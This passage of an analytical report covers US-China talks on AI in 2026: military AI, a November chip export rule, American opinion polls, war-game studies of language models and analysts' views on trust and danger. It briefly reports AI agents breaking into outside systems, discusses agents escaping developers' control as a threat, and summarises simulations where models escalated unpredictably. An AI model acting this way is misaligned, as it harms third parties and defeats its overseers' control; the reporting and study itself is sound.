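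China publishes far less about its spending. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its forces displayed large uncrewed submarines and combat drones designed to fly alongside piloted fighters. The display did not show how well the software works. The goal in Chinese doctrine is "intelligentization", and Qi places AI at the centre of Xi's plan to complete the basic modernisation of the armed forces by 2035. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

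Officially, both governments also want humans to stay in charge. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that some autonomous weapons pass a review by senior officials. China's position papers call for prudence and human control. Qi thinks these principles are compatible. But human judgment takes time, and saving time is a major reason to use military AI. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

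A reported incident from the Iran war illustrates Liao's worry. The Indian newspaper Jansatta relays a September 2026 media report that a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship as part of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces reportedly prepared to board the ship and sent up aircraft before a further check revealed the mistake. The Pentagon did not confirm the story. If it is true, humans were making all the decisions, so the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November would not have prevented the error. A working line between the two militaries might have helped, because Chinese officials could have said what the ship was carrying.

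Qi argues that the competition is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because each side wants to gain an advantage as well as protect what it has. If he is right, reassurance alone will not end it. He is most worried about nuclear forces, because AI may become better at finding hidden missiles. This danger gives both countries a reason to talk, but also gives China a reason to improve its own AI and hide its missiles better.

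There is little evidence that fear of military AI has slowed either country's programme. In June, Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, introduced two bills to protect human accountability and skills in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

### The American lead and the fear of copying

At the September summit, Trump put the American lead at one to two years but did not say what he was measuring (CBS News). The size of the lead depends heavily on the measure, since a country can be far ahead in chips but only slightly ahead in the models it trains on them.

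American officials have used their country's lead over China in AI both to justify talks and to refuse limits. In May Bessent did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead, and in June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September Trump refused to slow AI development because he wanted to keep the lead, and in November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A country confident in its lead can accept a warning line, which does not slow its companies down. Limits on development are harder to accept because they might let its rival catch up.

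Fear of copying makes Washington more protective. Shortly before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A developer can copy a model without stealing any code through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Beijing is protective too, and has blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

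If rivals can copy an advance within months, a lead is worth less, which should make a race less attractive, but the Trump administration has reacted by guarding the technology more closely. That could hamper the exchange on testing that Bessent expects, because an American company that explains how it tests a model may also reveal some of what the model can do.

### Why one danger can push both ways

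A dangerous capability makes restraint more valuable because a race would do more harm. It can also make leading more attractive, because the leader might use the capability against its rival or defend itself better. Bessent made the second argument when he returned from Shenzhen, telling CNBC that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the same interview he announced the understanding on human involvement in military operations, and he saw no conflict between that understanding and staying at the frontier.

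His argument about defence is partly right. Banks could repair their software because an American company had found the weaknesses first. But he also said that any AI-based attack "comes from" Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with the year's best-known break-ins. OpenAI's agents carried those out, and a larger American lead would not have prevented them.

A simple calculation helps to separate the two effects. Suppose a government thinks it has a chance *q* of winning the race. The winner gains *V* at the loser's expense, and each side expects to lose *D* through accidents, misuse and attacks along the way. If mutual restraint is worth 0 to both, racing is worth

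*q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *V* − *D* = (2*q* − 1) × *V* − *D*

so the government prefers restraint when *D* is greater than (2*q* − 1) × *V*. The numbers below are invented:

| Situation | Chance of winning (*q*) | Prize (*V*) | Harm (*D*) | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even race | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | −3 |
| Leader | 0.7 | 10 | 3 | +1 |
| Leader, after a capability that doubles both prize and harm | 0.7 | 20 | 6 | +2 |
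| Leader, after a danger that doubles only the harm | 0.7 | 10 | 6 | −2 |
| Country behind | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | −7 |

A more dangerous technology leads the country that is ahead to show restraint only if it increases the potential harm by more than the gain from winning. Hacking ability increases both, since a government can use it to spy on or sabotage a rival. Terrorists with pathogens and AI agents that escape their developers' control mainly increase the harm, because they threaten the winner too. Washington should therefore find it easier to cooperate with Beijing on runaway agents than on hacking by states, and the incident channel fits that pattern.

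The calculation leaves out the possibility that each government overestimates its own chances. If both think *q* is 0.7, both will race. It also treats restraint as a draw, whereas a freeze today would preserve the American lead. A freeze would therefore be better for Washington and worse for Beijing than the table suggests, which may be one reason Qiushi's essay does not propose a slowdown.

So far the two governments have given up more for advantage than for restraint. A warning line requires them to give up almost nothing. American reviews of new models are still voluntary, although Bessent told Brown of Axios that the administration could intervene if a laboratory ignored safety concerns. When Axios asked him about AI executives who fear losing control of their models, he replied that "they should slow down", but he did not offer to make them. By contrast, the chip rule that Bessent's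 department wrote imposes real costs on American companies and their customers.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The US Commerce Department moved to stop this on 16 November, as Trump was setting off to meet Xi. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule has two main parts:

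- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs an American licence if the centre will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.
- Shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with some exceptions, because Washington suspects that chips pass through these countries to China.

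The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need about two years to perform as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The rule therefore affects Chinese companies that rent far too little computing power to train a leading model. Officials will still consider applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) calls the rule the Trump administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI exports.

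Suppliers will have to keep records of who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. These records resemble the usage logs researchers have proposed for verifying an AI agreement. But Washington will be collecting the information to hold China back, which may make Beijing less willing to accept similar record-keeping in a treaty.

Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, therefore also runs one of the two bodies behind the latest restrictions on its AI industry. Domestic politics explains the timing better than any change in relations with China does. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned in a related scandal. The rule may also have been a bargaining move. Trump often threatens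 or punishes China over technology before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the restrictions went against what the two leaders had agreed and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The foreign ministry accused the United States of economic coercion (NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*). The rule took effect two days later, on the day Trump and Xi met (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

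China's next move was milder than its words. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and other materials for the American market until 27 January 2027 (Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026)). In August, by contrast, it had answered other American restrictions with measures that included stricter controls on drone parts (Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026)). Friendship between the leaders might explain the milder response in November, but so might a wish to preserve the trade truce until it expires in January. The previous suspension lasted a year and the new one lasts two months, so China can still retaliate soon.

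### Warm summits and tighter controls

Friendly and hostile steps have often come close together:

| Date | Friendlier step | More hostile step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi promise human control over nuclear use | Xi criticises American export controls at the same meeting |
| May 2026 | Agreement to start AI talks; Washington reportedly clears about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips | None on AI chips |
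| August 2026 | None | China tightens controls on drone parts after new American restrictions |
| September 2026 | Agreement on an AI incident channel | Trump refuses to slow American AI development |
| 16–19 November 2026 | Warm meeting in Shenzhen; Bessent reports an understanding on military AI | American chip rule comes out and takes effect |
| 24 November 2026 | China extends its suspension of controls on minerals | None |

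Friendly relations between the leaders do not reliably predict American policy on chips. Washington reportedly allowed more sales around one friendly summit and restricted access just before another. In Shenzhen, Trump called Xi his friend while sitting between Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, both of whose agencies had helped draft the new controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Zhu Feng, a specialist in international relations at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year's three but did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China.

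Hostile policy may give Beijing a reason to be friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing wants to stay close to Trump because others in his administration are behind the latest controls. On this view, the warmth in Shenzhen was partly a response to the chip dispute and did not show that the dispute was fading.

Both governments have also tried to keep chips and AI safety apart. In May Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for AI talks. Stanciuc reports that the American proposal in September left out chip controls. The dispute over chips got in the way in Geneva in 2024. Six months later Xi complained about "small yard, high fences", his phrase for the American controls, but he accepted the promise on nuclear weapons at the same meeting (KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first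 step to limit AI* (2024)). The dispute has therefore not prevented modest agreements, whether the mood was cool or warm. It could do more damage to a limit on computing power, because that agreement would be about chips.

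## Surveys, experiments and war games

Most Americans say they want limits on AI weapons and cooperation with China on the dangers of AI, although most also dislike China and don't trust its government to keep its word. Their support for building AI weapons rises when a question mentions that other countries are doing so, and their support for cooperation falls sharply when a question specifies what the United States would give up. Polls therefore suggest that hostility toward China reduces public support for AI arms control less than fear of falling behind does. War games and simulations provide less evidence about hostility because their designers have mostly varied other factors.

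### Banning weapons, or building them if others do

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national security. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. If other countries developed them first, 53% would support it and 32% would oppose it. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

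Despite that headline, the question was about other countries in general, so the shift can't show whether people would react differently to China than to a friendly country. It is good evidence that people fear being at a disadvantage, which is how a security dilemma begins. It also suggests that some Americans would accept a limit if they were confident that rivals were keeping to it.

In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults, giving them a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking for their opinions (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It found that 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats supported the treaty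 almost equally. The arguments against it, including the argument that enemies could gain the upper hand, were convincing to 60% to 64% of respondents, while 74% to 81% found the arguments in favour convincing.

Support for the treaty had been 81% in March 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who called China an enemy also fell. If hostility towards China were the main influence on support for a ban, support should have risen. But two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and the proposal was for an international treaty, not a deal with Beijing.

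Later polls also found that most Americans want humans to make decisions about killing. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted in March for an advocacy group, found that 75% of 2,200 adults wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force. Asked whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life, 57% said no and 29% said yes.

Another survey included a middle option. In February 2026, 49% of 1,976 adults wanted to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% wanted to deploy them (ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026)). An agreement based on the more popular option would be difficult because a rival would have to trust a country with a finished weapon not to deploy it in a crisis, and loading new software can take very little time.

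### Cooperation or the lead

The highest figures for cooperation with China come from a poll that YouGov ran for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. It surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 10 and 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Yu's *民意反差：八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作* ("A contrast in public opinion: eight in ten Americans favour US-China cooperation on AI safety"), 85% chose working with China to reduce AI risks when the alternative was winning the AI race as soon as possible. Only 34% thought the United States should treat China as an adversary in AI development, with 46% of those aged 65 and over holding this view but 15% of those under 30.

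Other polls from the same month show how much the wording matters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 81% put safety above staying ahead in innovation, but 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China (Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, "86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies"). A Politico poll asked more directly whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Respondents were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

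In May 2026, just after Trump's trip to Beijing, YouGov surveyed 1,068 adults for *U.S.-China Relations* (2026). In the survey, 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and 15% a more distant one. But only 10% thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, while 53% thought they should not.

| Poll (2026) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu (September) | Work with China on AI risks, or win the race quickly? | 85% chose working with China |
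| Sada El-Balad (September) | Put safety ahead of leading the race? | 81% yes |
| Sada El-Balad (September) | Is it important to keep competing with China? | 69% yes |
| Goddard (September) | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind? | Split |
| YouGov (May) | Should companies share AI research with Chinese companies? | 10% yes, 53% no |

The answers are consistent, because sharing commercial research differs from agreeing on limits. But verifying a limit would also require American companies to reveal something about their work, and the 85% who wanted cooperation did not have to consider that.

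YouGov also asked about medical research, and 39% thought companies should share it with Chinese companies, almost four times as many as supported sharing AI research. Relations with China were the same for both questions, so dislike of China can't explain the difference. People probably think AI has more military value or that the United States has a bigger lead to lose in AI.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead as a result, although some other polls that mention a tradeoff find the public divided. When people rate several goals separately, competing with China ranks fairly low. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly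 under half said so of competing with China (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider that competition important, and theirs are the votes a Republican president has most reason to fear losing.

The best survey evidence that hostility matters comes from the research organisation RAND, which questioned 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high (RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025)). People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were not clearly more worried about China leading. RAND concluded that this worry comes from people's general view of China and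 not from fears about AI itself.

RAND's conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would be to ask the same people how they feel about China and see whether those who dislike it most are also the most worried about its AI.

### Deals with a government people distrust

In autumn 2023, the year Americans disliked China most, the Peace Research Center Prague and the polling company Ipsos questioned 5,002 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Almost 90% approved of a new nuclear arms control deal with China, according to the center's *Public Support for Nuclear Arms Control* (2024). More than a third in each country thought the strongest argument against it was that China would probably cheat. Respondents wanted a deal mainly to reduce the risk of nuclear war and to improve US-China relations.

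This is strong evidence against the idea that a hostile public will reject any agreement. Some respondents even saw an agreement as a way to reduce the hostility, whereas other people want relations to improve first. But the deal was hypothetical and nobody was campaigning against it.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found in about 2024 that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI development. Two-thirds of Democrats agreed. Any of them who still support an agreement must expect inspectors to catch cheating, think a broken agreement is better than none, or not have considered the problem. Campaigners against a treaty could use this distrust to win over the last group.

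*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the most detailed test of what shapes attitudes to military AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in January 2026, in nine countries including China, Taiwan and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.

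Trust in China was not associated with support for military AI in any of the nine countries. Other attitudes were:

- A respondent who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher supported military AI by 0.45 points more.
- Each point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, went with 0.17 points more support.
- Each point of concern about AI's risks went with 0.10 points *more* support, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted.

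They suggest that people who find AI dangerous may want their own army to have it because they expect other armies to. Or these people may simply think AI is powerful, for good and ill. The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The result for trust in China is evidence against a simple link between hostility and support for arming, but distrust of Russia was associated with more support for military AI in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. Russia was fighting a war in Europe at the time, so distrust may matter only when people feel directly threatened. People can also support military AI and still want a treaty that limits it.

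### What Chinese respondents think

In the nine-country survey, people in China and Taiwan supported military AI more than people in the other countries did. They also distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses, but the fully autonomous lethal system was still the least popular use in every country. Its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. The Chinese public therefore doesn't seem to demand a ban on such weapons, though it would probably accept one more readily than a ban on military AI in general.

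*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, found that Chinese respondents also gave autonomous weapons the most support in an experiment that covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers told some participants that the enemy was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state, and varied what they said about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that the risk affected support in similar ways in all four countries, but the enemy's identity had no significant effect. The experiment shows that people care more about mistakes than about which enemy they face, but because both enemies were hostile, it doesn't show how people would treat a less hostile one.

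People in China support regulating AI development more than pausing it. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Chinese research group, found that about 27% of a Chinese sample wanted developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, but 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks* compares these figures with its own survey, in which students were less keen on a pause. It also cites an estimate that 51% of American adults would support one.

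Chinese polls need more caution than American ones. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, explains that researchers struggle to find representative samples and get honest answers. Agreement with official policy may also mean little when people can't openly oppose it. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet debate about AI in China to control rather than consent. Chinese leaders therefore have less to fear from the public than American leaders do when they sign or reject a limit, so these surveys are a weak guide to what Beijing will do.

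### How opinion and policy affect each other

Public opinion can influence the people who negotiate arms control. *Atomic Responsiveness* describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy roles. The experiment varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike in realistic scenarios. When support was high, participants were notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. Officials might respond to public support for arms control in the same way, though the experiment didn't test that.

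Leaders also influence the public. Most people know little about arms control, so they rely on simple ideas and on cues from politicians and experts, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*. The warm summits of 2026 may have been such a cue, and a president who denounced a treaty could probably reduce support for it quickly. Public hostility is then partly a result of leaders' decisions, which makes it a poor independent explanation of them.

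### Experiments on the arms race

The research group GovAI asked 2,000 American adults in June 2018 about an AI arms race with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, describes how it randomly assigned them to read different messages. A control group read only that analysts believed an arms race was beginning. The others also read one of three short news articles:

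- one in which a security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- one that quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war;
- one that gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

All participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

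On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. GovAI found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the two ratings, so someone's support for cooperation barely predicted their support for investment. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with investing in military AI by 27%. The Hawking article warned of the same danger but did not have that effect, so the result may depend on the wording or the speaker. The nationalist article made little difference, perhaps because many people had already heard its argument.

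The conservative poll on trust in the Chinese Communist Party also asked people to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Afterward, the share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. Together with Gallup's question about rivals, this suggests that the prospect of losing a lead affects a substantial minority. None of these studies varied how friendly or trustworthy China seemed while keeping its AI capabilities the same, so they cannot separate the effect of hostility from that of fear of falling behind.

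### War games with people and models

In a war game, players decide what governments should do in an invented crisis. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same US-China crisis, which did not involve nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that the models also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. Games played by models that treat a moderate opponent like a fanatical one can't show how much hostility matters.

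In earlier simulations, models played only against each other. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each lead an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 options ranging from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their finding that all five models tested were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. Fujimoto and Benz add that 12 newer models behaved similarly in a 2025 study, and that better reasoning did not remove the danger.

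Payne's simulation used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. Sometimes the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one and disclosed the accident only to the side responsible.

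No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when each side found the other credible. These results seem discouraging for agreement between rivals, but they depend heavily on the rules. Every game had a winner, so the two sides could not both do well by holding back. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%.

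Jensen and colleagues tested arms control directly. Experts wrote 25 scenarios in which a state must decide whether to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread. Eight American and Chinese models advised the state, answering each version five times. Their recommendations differed widely:

- ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended cooperation in 59% of its answers, and GPT-5.2 in 56%.
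- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in 31%, and GLM-4.7, another Chinese model, in 28%.

The most and least cooperative models were both Chinese, so the developer's nationality doesn't explain the difference. Every model's answers also depended on which real country it was advising. But the researchers left present-day alliances out of the scenarios so that they could swap countries, and they didn't compare friendly relations with hostile ones.

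The choice between cooperating and refusing may have been misleading. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the arms control questions with the option "None of the above", the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Real negotiators spend most of their time on conditions, such as inspections and the right to withdraw, so the low rates of cooperation probably overstate how often the models would reject an agreement.

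All five runs gave the same answer to only 65% of the arms control prompts, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick chose whichever option came second 65% of the time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and companies have since released stronger models. These simulations are useful warnings for governments that take advice from AI, but they are very weak evidence about which arms control agreements Washington and Beijing would sign.

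### Putting odds on an agreement

A small experiment asked 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, to estimate the chances of four US-China agreements in the next 100 years. About half of them first had to imagine being an American president whose advisers recommend attacking China because it is about to hand its military to a self-improving AI. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* gives the results:

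| Agreement within 100 years | Without the crisis story | After the crisis story |
|---|---|---|
| Some agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates rose after the story, which fits the view that danger makes agreement between enemies more likely. But 38% of those who read it also authorised the attack. Each group had about 21 people and the combined p-value was 0.04, so the increase could easily disappear in a larger study. The participants were also estimating what governments would do in general, not in the crisis they had just read about. The order of the estimates is more believable than their size, because participants rated more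 demanding agreements as less likely with or without the story.

GovAI had asked a similar question in its 2018 survey. On average, Americans put the chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI systems follow human values at 48%, and on preventing AI surveillance that violates civil liberties at 40%. Neither set of numbers can be checked against what happens, because GovAI gave no deadline and "some agreement" on biological and chemical weapons is vague, since both countries have already joined treaties that ban developing them by any means.

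A useful forecast would specify a date, a public text from both governments and a minimum commitment. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that Washington and Beijing will publish matching statements by the end of 2027 that restrict a military use of AI other than nuclear launch decisions. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen would not count yet, but a joint text with the same content would. Inspections would need a separate forecast, because the two governments could publish such statements without letting anyone check compliance.

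## How analysts weigh bad relations against the other drivers

Most specialists on US-China talks about AI don't estimate the odds of an agreement, but their arguments imply predictions, and the events of 2026 test some of those predictions. The specialists disagree about what is preventing an agreement. Some say the governments must trust each other before they can accept limits, while others expect shared danger to lead them to cooperate even without trust. Still others think the outcome depends on which country is ahead, or that little will happen until there is a disaster or a change in domestic politics.

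### Trust before limits

Xiao (2026) explains in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western governments tend to think rules and openness build trust over time, whereas Chinese diplomats usually treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. Without trust, each side judges a proposal first by whether it would help the other. AI deepens the suspicion because outsiders can't easily tell what a complex system is for or how dangerous it is. Beijing may therefore see more risk than benefit in formal cooperation on such a sensitive technology, even if it shares Washington's fear of accidents.

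Xiao thinks AI is starting to undermine this logic. A system that escapes control can do harm in any country, whatever its alliances, so the two governments need to agree on the risks more than they need to trust each other's intentions. She considers full strategic trust over AI unrealistic and recommends narrow technical cooperation that doesn't depend on it, such as sharing information about AI failures and setting up crisis channels. In 2025 she had called rebuilding basic trust the only viable path. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she also hopes that small exchanges will create some trust, which is close to the Western view.

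Her colleague Sun Chenghao puts more weight on trust. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he argues that distrust and the difficulty of verification rule out much openness about nuclear forces for now. He would start by inviting Britain, France and Russia to join the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, and by cooperating on civilian matters such as disaster forecasting. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic, and suggests that experts could instead break the process into steps, work out where AI adds the most risk and agree on red lines. These red lines would be more precise than the 2024 promise, though no easier to check.

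If trust has to come first, easy civilian steps should precede military ones, and limits should follow only after years of working together. Some of this has happened. Xiao published her list in March 2026, and in September the two governments agreed to set up the AI incident channel. But their first agreement on AI, in 2024, came when neither trusted the other, and it concerned nuclear weapons, the most sensitive subject. The lack of limits after the friendly summits of 2026 is consistent with the view that trust must come first, because leaders who get on well may still expect each other's governments to cheat.

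The lack of a common subject may have hindered the 2024 US-China talks more than the lack of trust did. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thinks the two sides went to Geneva expecting to discuss different things. China has since begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. If shared technical knowledge is enough to make talks possible, governments needn't wait for trust. But one laboratory is weak evidence about a whole country, and the documents that accompanied DeepSeek's v4 model in April omitted safeguards common in American laboratories, according to The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026).

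### Danger as a reason to negotiate

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made a prominent case that danger can lead rivals to cooperate. They recount that Washington and Moscow found some shared interests even as each tried to win the nuclear arms race. Neither wanted fallout over its own people, or nuclear weapons in the hands of terrorists or more states. The two countries therefore stopped testing in the atmosphere, backed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and told each other how they secured their own. Kissinger and Allison thought that the United States and China had a similar but brief opportunity, because only they could train the most advanced AI models.

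Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison rejected both a pause in AI development and a world authority over AI, because they thought a great power wouldn't forgo a technology that its rival might use to threaten its survival. They proposed instead that Biden and Xi talk privately when both were in San Francisco in November 2023. The two presidents met there and agreed to start talks on AI.

Kissinger had been more doubtful in 2019. "With AI, the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons," he told an audience at MIT, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). The 2023 article concedes that AI is harder to observe than missiles, but doesn't explain how to persuade a government to reveal something more useful when secret.

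Jake Sullivan, who negotiated with Beijing as Biden's national security adviser, thinks fierce competition makes diplomacy essential. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) cites the 2024 promise as proof that the two countries can manage a risk while competing. He concedes that AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make it harder to control. He points to the familiar problems of verification, dual use and private developers, and adds that some threats come from terrorists or from AI itself and that experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance.

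Sullivan has an interest in presenting the promise as important, but he admits it was hard to get. It took more than a year, partly because China was wary of American proposals and partly because of Russia. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would expose a disagreement with its partner by accepting it. China's friendship with Russia, as well as its rivalry with the United States, may have delayed the promise. If a statement that constrained China so little took that long, a real limit could take too long to keep up with AI.

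Stokes and Remler, the CNAS researchers who consider military AI the easiest subject for talks, want the two militaries to be ready for cases such as an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target or an autonomous drone ship colliding with another country's vessel. If the militaries had discussed such cases beforehand, they could more easily tell an accident from an attack. Some critics think talks encourage concessions, but Stokes and Remler reply that a channel also lets Washington deliver warnings. They add that talks needn't constrain American forces more than Chinese ones, since the United States already has a policy on military AI that its diplomats can promote.

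A year earlier, *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the same think tank, CNAS, gave a much less hopeful assessment. It rated the potential for US-China cooperation as low on the norms of AI warfare and medium-low on catastrophic risks, and advised Washington to pursue decisive technical superiority instead. Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, agrees that neither side is likely to give up a military advantage in AI, but thinks the risk of losing control gives them a basis for talks.

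Danger can also make the race faster. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that both governments know advanced AI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first, so each has a reason to launch an unfinished system. This assumes that both expect the first country to get it to win everything. Some Americans in the technology industry do expect this, but The Economist reports that Chinese experts tend to see AI mainly as a source of economic growth. If so, Beijing has less reason to take the risk, although that might change if it came to share those Americans' view.

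The events of 2026 support the danger argument for more modest measures, but give it less support for limits. Washington returned to the subject after Claude Mythos Preview had exposed weaknesses in banks' software, and proposed the incident channel after AI agents had broken into outside systems. Shortly before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. Trump refused that month to slow it down.

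Stokes and Remler's ranking has not had a clear test, because the incident channel is not specifically military and Beijing has not confirmed the November understanding on military AI.

### Who is ahead

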